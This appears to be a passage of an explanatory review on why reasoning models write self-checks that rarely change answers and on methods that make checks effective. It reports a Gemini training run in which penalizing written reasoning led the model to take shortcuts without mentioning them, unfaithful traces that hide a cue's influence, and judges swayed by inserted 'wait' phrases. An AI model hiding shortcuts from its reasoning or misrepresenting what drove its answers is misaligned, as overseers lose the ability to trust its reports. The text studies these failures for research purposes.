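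Adding a second reward for causal importance or sufficiency raised the traces' scores on both measures but left accuracy about the same. This is the best evidence that the outcome reward doesn't distinguish between traces that differ greatly in their influence on the answer, since both kinds could earn similar rewards for correct answers.

Tasks that began with high scores on the two measures tended to end with high scores. On eight tasks where the traces had become almost irrelevant, the researchers first trained the model on traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 of these examples, causal importance ended at around 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and accuracy also improved. Imitation can therefore teach a model useful reasoning as well as empty phrases.

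These results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and they concern whole traces. A self-check that confirms a correct answer would have low causal importance even if it could have caught an error. Falling scores may also mean that the model has learned to solve a puzzle in a single pass, which would make the trace unnecessary but not deceptive. Sufficiency is also an imperfect measure because a trace can be useful to the model while leaving out details already in the question.

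Training with outcome rewards can remove empty phrases. Kou and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait." The model then wrote "wait" 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it produced more than 3 million tokens without using the word, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

"Wait" also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit on output length, which might otherwise have favored shorter traces. When they used "Next" in place of "Wait," training removed most of those too, so the effect was not specific to self-checks. The experiment suggests that a model easily loses a recently learned habit that brings no advantage. OLMo-3's training, by contrast, strengthened a habit the model had learned from far more data. The training methods also differed, and Kou and colleagues' method did not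 increase the use of "wait" even when they started from OLMo-3's base model.

### Extra text that helps whatever it says

Training might also favor checks for reasons unrelated to checking. Earlier experiments showed that models can compute while processing rows of dots, and that training on traces with more reflection mainly improved first answers. Maze experiments at Arizona State University suggest that even a trace about the wrong problem can be useful.

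In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included traces of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising-looking squares first. Each step in a trace had a precise meaning, so a program could check whether the trace was valid, which is rarely possible with traces in ordinary language.

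For comparison, the researchers trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths but swapped the traces between mazes, so these models saw a search through one maze followed by the solution to another. They later trained both kinds of model with reinforcement learning, using GRPO. The table shows results on new mazes of the type each model had trained on.

| Mazes and traces in training | Correct paths before → after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among correct answers, before → after |
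|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97% → 98% |
| Mazes without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Cave-like mazes, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81% → 43% |
| Cave-like mazes, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

A model trained without traces solved only 10 percent of the mazes without loops, so the swapped traces helped a lot even though their steps had nothing to do with the maze. The third row gives further evidence about outcome rewards, because the model found many more correct paths while the share of valid traces fell by almost half.

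Mixing correct and swapped traces lowered accuracy, but it recovered when nearly all the traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a consistent pattern may matter more than a meaningful one.

It is less clear how the swapped traces helped. They gave the model thousands of extra passes before it answered and far more text to learn from during training. The comparison with the model trained without traces doesn't separate these effects. The traces also contained no self-checks. Most of the models had never seen human language, but the researchers report broadly similar results after training Qwen3-8B, a much larger pretrained model, on the same kinds of data.

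*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their warning against reading human purposes into traces, cites related experiments on ordinary language. Models trained on wrong intermediate steps but right answers sometimes did better at question answering than models trained on correct steps. Another group found that small models still improved at mathematics after training on traces with many wrong calculations.

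They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. The addition is useful if it raises the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct answer | question + added text) > P(correct answer | question)

The added text can meet this condition without making sense to a person. On this view, "Wait, let me verify" might help because the words lead to better continuations, even if no check follows. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the idea as speculative.

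Trace length is also an unreliable guide to effort in these mazes. The length of the model's traces closely followed how much searching A* needed on familiar mazes, but this relation disappeared on unfamiliar ones. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces even for an empty grid, where A* needs very little search. A model could similarly write long checks on easy questions because its training examples contained long checks.

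The maze results show that meaningful text isn't always necessary, but they can't show that the text of ordinary traces is meaningless. The model that Zhu and colleagues taught to multiply, for example, used the digits it had written. Side benefits may cause ceremonial checks, but showing that they do would require an experiment that replaces self-checks with unrelated text of the same length during both training and use.

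### An audience for careful-looking traces

In Meyer and Rowan's theory, organizations keep up ceremonies because doing so earns them legitimacy with outsiders. This could explain ceremonial self-checks only if a reader or grader preferred traces that look careful and that preference influenced training.

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, so these judges are a possible audience. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Judges from the DeepSeek family tended to favor whichever answer came second. On one set of pairs, R1 agreed with the human choice 85 percent of the time when the better answer came second and 60 percent when it came first.

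The researchers then inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, which moved the DeepSeek judges further toward the second. Wang and colleagues call this "superficial reflection bias" and suggest that the judges treat earlier text as reasoning and later text as a conclusion. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, showed it too, so the bias is not limited to reasoning models.

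The experiment shows that words associated with reflection can shift a judge's verdict without adding relevant information. It doesn't show that a judge gives a higher mark to an answer that contains a self-check, because the phrase belonged to neither answer. On factual questions, R1's accuracy hardly depended on the order of the options, which fits Meyer and Rowan's expectation that appearances matter most where quality is hard to test.

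Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested claims of checking more directly and found nearly the opposite. An AI assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Five other models evaluated the recommendation using customer reviews of the restaurants, which always included the evidence of any error. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of its work, from no account to a detailed one that falsely claimed to have verified the requirement the restaurant failed to meet.

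The reviewers caught at least 99 percent of the wrong recommendations on average, whatever the account said. But when the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the models rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations with no account and 60 percent with the most detailed accounts. One Qwen model's rejection rate rose from 58 to 96 percent, while the rates for two Claude models changed much less.

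Many of the rejections happened because the reviewers couldn't match the evidence to a restaurant. Adding the names fixed this, but three of the five models still rejected correct recommendations more often when the account was more elaborate. They seemed to count any requirement they couldn't confirm as failed. If these models had been used as judges in training, they would have discouraged displays of checking.

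This doesn't refute the sociological explanation. A ceremony should work best on an audience that can't or won't examine the evidence, but these reviewers could see it and had been told that the assistant was sometimes wrong. The judge's design may also matter. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) suggests that models that reason before giving a verdict are less influenced by features such as an answer's length.

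People may be easier to impress. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment by Palod and others in which participants could not verify a model's answers themselves. Those who saw a reasoning trace or a summary of it trusted the answers more, whether right or wrong, and accepted more wrong answers than those who saw only the answer. The experiment tested whole traces, so it doesn't show how much of the extra trust came from self-checks.

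Another experiment they describe suggests that human approval and training value can conflict. R1's long, wandering traces were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the least interpretable and found them hard to follow. The traces people found clearest produced less accurate models. A developer who selected traces only for their effect on accuracy might therefore not choose the ones people like.

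Developers have reasons to care about appearances. DeepSeek-AI publicized the "aha moment," and Phan complains that AI companies advertise self-checking as a feature. DeepSeek also began R1's training with readable example traces, a step it had left out for R1-Zero. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, this step lowered accuracy without measurably improving the validity of the traces. If so, DeepSeek gave up some performance to make the traces more readable.

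But readability is a reasonable goal, and choosing readable examples doesn't necessarily reward empty checks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic generally don't show users the full traces of their commercial models, so users can't reward particular sentences in them. Human preferences could still influence traces indirectly, through the choice of training examples or through ratings of summaries and final answers. None of these studies shows that readers' approval leads to ceremonial checks.

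### Penalties on the written reasoning

A developer can also change what a model writes by grading the trace itself. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

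Anyone judging the model by its traces would have overestimated how much its behavior had improved. The result resembles the decoupled audits Power described, in which the records satisfy the auditor but no longer match the work. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The penalty in the Gemini case made the model leave something out. A reward for careful-looking reasoning might similarly make models add more checks without making the checks more effective. This inference is plausible, but the case contains no evidence about self-checks, and it was an accident in one company's training, not a planned experiment.

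Yu and colleagues faced a similar risk when they rewarded traces for sufficiency. A model could have earned the reward by copying the question into its trace, which would let GPT-4o-mini solve the problem without any help from the reasoning. They therefore removed paraphrases of the question and measured the traces again. The improvement remained, so in this case the reward did more than change how the traces looked.

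### Which causes have experimental support?

Imitation is the best-supported explanation for where the words come from. Adding reasoning traces to a model's training data usually makes it write "wait," and reinforcement learning without such data usually doesn't. Experiments also show that outcome rewards can leave in place reasoning that doesn't contribute to the answer, although they measured whole traces, not individual checks. Together, these two causes could produce empty checks even without an audience, because the model copies the form of a check from its data and nothing in training specifically removes it.

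Experiments with mazes and artificial tasks support the existence of side benefits, but their role in self-checking is conjecture, as is the role of an audience. Judges and readers respond to how reasoning looks, sometimes with more suspicion rather than more trust, but no link has been established between their response and a model's training. Google's accident shows that such a link can exist when a developer grades the trace.

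Ineffective checks may not need any of these explanations. A model that tries to find an error but lacks the necessary knowledge, or repeats the misunderstanding that caused the error, will write a check that fails even if its training rewarded only genuine attempts.

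## How can checks be made to work?

A check is most dependable when the verdict comes from something other than the model, such as a program that tests code or verifies a proof. Where no such program exists, developers can improve error detection by hiding the first answer from the checker or translating the trace into a form that a program can partly test. But a correct verdict is useful only if the model can act on it. Other methods save computation or make traces more informative without improving the checks.

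### Skipping checks that rarely find errors

*Self-Verification Dilemma* examined how four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters checked their work on competition mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 labeled 85 to 95 percent of the checks as confirming the earlier result. A human expert also labeled 1,000 steps in which a model reflected on its work, and classed 518 as reconsidering the approach, 428 as confirmatory checks and 54 as corrective checks. About 11 percent of those 482 checks therefore corrected something, compared with the 2 percent or less that Kang and colleagues usually found after the first answer. One likely reason for the higher figure is that it includes checks of intermediate steps.

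The researchers then tried to make the model skip the unnecessary checks. They collected 10,000 checks from the model's earlier traces and labeled each as necessary or unnecessary. While the model works on a new problem, a small classifier detects sentences that begin a check. A search program then finds the 30 most similar earlier checks, and if more than 80 percent of them were labeled unnecessary, it inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking. The table shows averages over five sets of problems.

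| Model | Accuracy with all checks | Accuracy with every detected check suppressed | Accuracy with selective suppression | Text saved by selective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 8.6% |
| R1-trained Qwen, 7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Suppressing every check lowered accuracy in all three models, which is evidence that some of the checks were working. Selective suppression made little difference to accuracy, and the small gains could easily be due to chance, since three of the five problem sets have only 30 or 40 problems. The savings of up to 20.3 percent reported in the abstract come from suppressing every check. Selective suppression saved at most 16.8 percent on any set.

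When the inserted sentence was weak, such as "No need to check," the model sometimes started the same check again and got stuck in a loop. A more serious problem is that the labeling rules treat a check that missed a real error like one that confirmed a correct result, so the method may learn to skip ineffective checks where a better check is needed. The method saves computation, as do ending a trace when a probe is confident and pruning low-scoring steps, but none of the three repairs either link of a working check.

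### Training traces to reveal influences

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to write traces from which a reader can predict their behavior. The main version of the method has five steps:

1. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one answer.
2. The model answers the question with and without the cue.
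3. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the trace and the answer, and predicts what the first model answered without the cue. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful.
4. The first model rewrites its unfaithful traces to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to write one that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. Training makes the faithful traces more probable and the unfaithful ones less so. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for up to six rounds.

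On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first detected 12 percent of the cases in which a cue had changed GPT-OSS 120B's answer. After training, it detected 87 percent, with false alarms in fewer than 3 percent of the other cases. The low rate of false alarms matters because a model could detect every case by attributing every answer to a cue. Instructions without training worked much less well, even when they described the test.

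In one example, a woman had eaten a donut that her husband was saving. She asked whether this was wrong and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model called the act minor in its trace and answered no. After training, it argued in its trace that the act was wrong, then stated that it would adjust its response to match her view. It still answered no, so the training had changed the trace but not the influence of her opinion.

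The method worked poorly for cues against an option, such as those marking it as incorrect. A combined score for detections and false alarms rose only from 53 to 57 percent for these cues, compared with 34 to 72 percent for cues in favor of an option. In another version, the simulator predicted answers to related questions instead, and its accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Training on one version did not help with the other, and it usually lowered the model's accuracy on the questions themselves by 1 or 2 points.

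Developers could adapt Hase and Potts's method to self-checks, which their study did not cover, by altering the checked result instead of adding a cue. Developers would then reward traces that let a simulator tell whether the alteration would change the final answer. A model trained this way might write fewer misleading checks, but it wouldn't necessarily get better at finding errors.

### Hiding the first answer from the checker

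In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions that would test the facts in it, answer those questions, and revise the draft. A model that can see its draft while answering the questions may repeat the draft's mistakes, so in the "factored" version it answers each question in a fresh prompt that doesn't contain the draft.

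A model that lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York may correctly answer Chicago when asked separately where she was born, and then remove her name. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17 percent of the names were correct, but it answered about 70 percent of the separate questions correctly. The model often had the knowledge but failed to use it while writing the list.

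The researchers compared three ways of running the checks on 56 such questions.

| Method | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Share of names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Draft visible during the check | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Draft hidden, questions answered together | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Draft hidden, questions answered separately | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

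Most of the improvement came from asking specific questions, and hiding the draft added a little more. The checks also removed about a third of the correct names. With so few questions, the lists contained only about 33 correct names in total before checking, so the differences between the versions are uncertain.

On biographies, the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker accepted rose from 55.9 percent to 60.8 percent with the draft visible and to 63.7 percent with it hidden. It reached 71.4 percent when the model also had to compare each new answer explicitly with the draft. The biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, mainly because they contained fewer wrong facts.

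Questions such as "Where was she born?" also worked better than yes-or-no questions, because models tend to agree with a fact stated in the question. A remark like "Is 369 right? Yes" is therefore a poorly designed check, even if the model makes a real attempt at it.

Hiding the draft doesn't help if the model makes the same error again, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment with medical images, or if it lacks a fact it needs, as in the chemistry experiment.

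### Testing a trace as a program

A program can check the arithmetic in a trace, but the arithmetic can be correct even when the plan is wrong. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, studied Llama 2 7B on grade-school mathematics and found that 67 percent of the wrong traces contained no false equation. A detector that looked only for flaws inside the trace flagged 12 percent of the solutions with a wrong plan, but 18 percent of the correct solutions.

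Hegde's alternative treats the trace as a program and tests it on a changed question. In the problem about duck eggs, a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Llama wrongly multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and multiplied by 2 to get $82. The method turns this into a formula:

income = price × (eggs × 3 − 3 − 4)

If the price rises to $5, the formula predicts $205. The next step is to give the model the changed question. Llama answered $450, so the written procedure did not match what the model did, and the trace failed the test. The test does not require the correct answer, which is $18 for the original question.

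Hegde could test 847 traces this way, of which 32 percent were right. Of the 241 that passed, 61 percent were right. The test rejected 84 percent of the wrong traces but also 46 percent of the right ones, so detection was about 0.38. Many right traces failed because the model got the changed question wrong. A wrong trace passes when the model applies the same wrong plan to both questions.

Better detection did not improve the final answers much. Hegde had the model retry 540 questions that the first detector had flagged, 473 of which it had answered wrongly. The retries repaired 58 wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones, for a net gain of 8. Hegde derives a general condition for when retries pay off:

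share of flagged answers that are wrong > D ÷ (R + D)

Retries repaired 12.3 percent of the flagged wrong answers (R) and spoiled 74.6 percent of the flagged right answers (D), so at least 86 percent of the flagged answers had to be wrong for retries to help overall. Even with a perfect detector, 540 retries would have corrected only about 66 of the 1,319 test answers.

These rates come from a weak model that solved 28 percent of the problems on its first attempt, so they are weak evidence about current models. The condition, however, applies to any model. A model that rarely changes right answers to wrong ones, like the one Kumar and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to revise its work, can benefit from much less accurate flags.

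### Translating steps into a checkable form

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check as much of a trace as possible and leaves the rest to a language model. One model lists the question's facts, assumptions and constraints without seeing the trace, so it can't omit a constraint just because the trace violates it. The method also translates the trace into a formal language in which each step is marked with the earlier steps it depends on.

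A program then recalculates the arithmetic, looks for circular reasoning and tests the constraints that the translation expressed as formulas. For example, it can reject a robot's route if one position is on a forbidden square. A language model judges the remaining steps one at a time. If either finds an error, the original model gets a report naming the faulty step and tries again, for up to five rounds.

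The table shows results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, which performed every role, along with the share of calculation steps that the program could check.

| | AIME 2025 | Planning a robot's route | Family relations in stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step answer | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |
| Calculation steps that the program checked | 80.7% | 62–71% | 2.8% |

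VeryTrace had a clear advantage in planning, where a program could test much of the work. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the program's checks with a language model's, accuracy on the longest planning tasks fell from 82 to 77 percent. On family relations, where nearly everything depended on a language model's judgment, VeryTrace did no better than Chain-of-Verification. The gain on the AIME, from 83.3 to 90 percent, amounts to only two more right answers because the test has 30 problems.

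In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, VeryTrace accepted 9.7 percent of the wrong solutions and rejected 11.4 percent of the right ones, so detection was about 0.79. The remaining weakness is that the program checks a translation of the steps. If the translation silently corrects or distorts a step, the verdict does not apply to the original trace. The method also takes a lot of computation for long traces, because the number of checks grows with the number of steps.

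### A proof checker outside the model

Formal proofs go further, because a program can check every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language precise enough for a small program called a kernel to verify each inference.

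The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. The communities confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the library compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent proof checkers accept it. Experts had already examined the statement, which came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

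Other mathematicians repeated the checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that Lean's kernel accepted every one, and that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel, nanoda, found no errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that a third kernel, con-leche, also accepted the proof. A bug in one kernel would be unlikely to appear in all of them.

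The proof's correctness doesn't depend on anything Claude wrote while looking for it. The kernels would accept the proof even if every "let me verify" along the way had been empty, and they would reject an invalid step however carefully Claude appeared to check it. The proof's correctness also doesn't depend on a readable explanation. On November 22, Rubinstein's draft guide was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

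Checks work in mathematics because people can state in advance exactly what would count as success, and a program can test for it without sharing the model's mistakes. Software tests offer some of the same protection because they run the code, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

No program can decide whether a summary is fair or a business plan is wise. A reader who can't judge the result may look for signs of care instead. Meyer and Rowan expected inspection to become ceremonial in this situation, so their theory predicts the most ceremonial checks where outside checks are hardest to build. Nearly all the experiments on self-checks use questions with definite answers, so they can't test this prediction.

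### Correct feedback that goes unused

An accurate outside check can only detect errors, and the model still has to correct them. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 19 models responded to complete and correct feedback. The models wrote short texts that had to meet requirements such as an exact number of words or certain words in certain positions. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them.

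The strongest models almost always used the feedback successfully. Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size alone didn't explain the differences. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same Llama-written drafts to an exact length, Llama, the smaller model, succeeded 76 percent of the time and Qwen 17 percent.

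In 79 to 90 percent of the failed runs, depending on the kind of requirement, the model at some point returned a draft identical to an earlier one. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when the program's feedback was to remove up to 10 words or add up to 20. These models received a correct verdict but often changed nothing that mattered, so the failure was in how they responded to the check.

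Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier drafts and feedback when a model had begun to repeat itself. In 83 such cases, Llama became 42 percentage points more likely to write something new on the next attempt, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22 percent.

### How to test a given self-check

Someone who can restart a model from an edited trace can measure detection and response as in the example with 369 and 379 seats:

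1. Confirm independently that the checked result is right, and cut the trace just before the check begins.
2. Restart the model many times with the right result, and equally often with a plausible wrong one everywhere the result appears. Compare how often it calls each one wrong.
3. Keep the result fixed, write the verdict by hand, and compare how often the answer changes after "wrong" and after "right."
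4. Repeat the test with errors that the model made itself, since it may catch planted errors more easily.

The edit in step 2 has to be consistent, because a model may detect a mismatch between two numbers without checking either. Each condition also needs enough runs, because chance alone can shift a measured difference by up to about 14 percentage points in either direction with 100 runs per condition, and by up to about 31 with 20.

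Users of commercial products usually can't edit a trace, but they can paste a correct solution and a version with a planted error into separate new conversations and ask neutrally whether each is correct. This measures how well the model checks a solution when asked, although the check in the original trace may have been better or worse.
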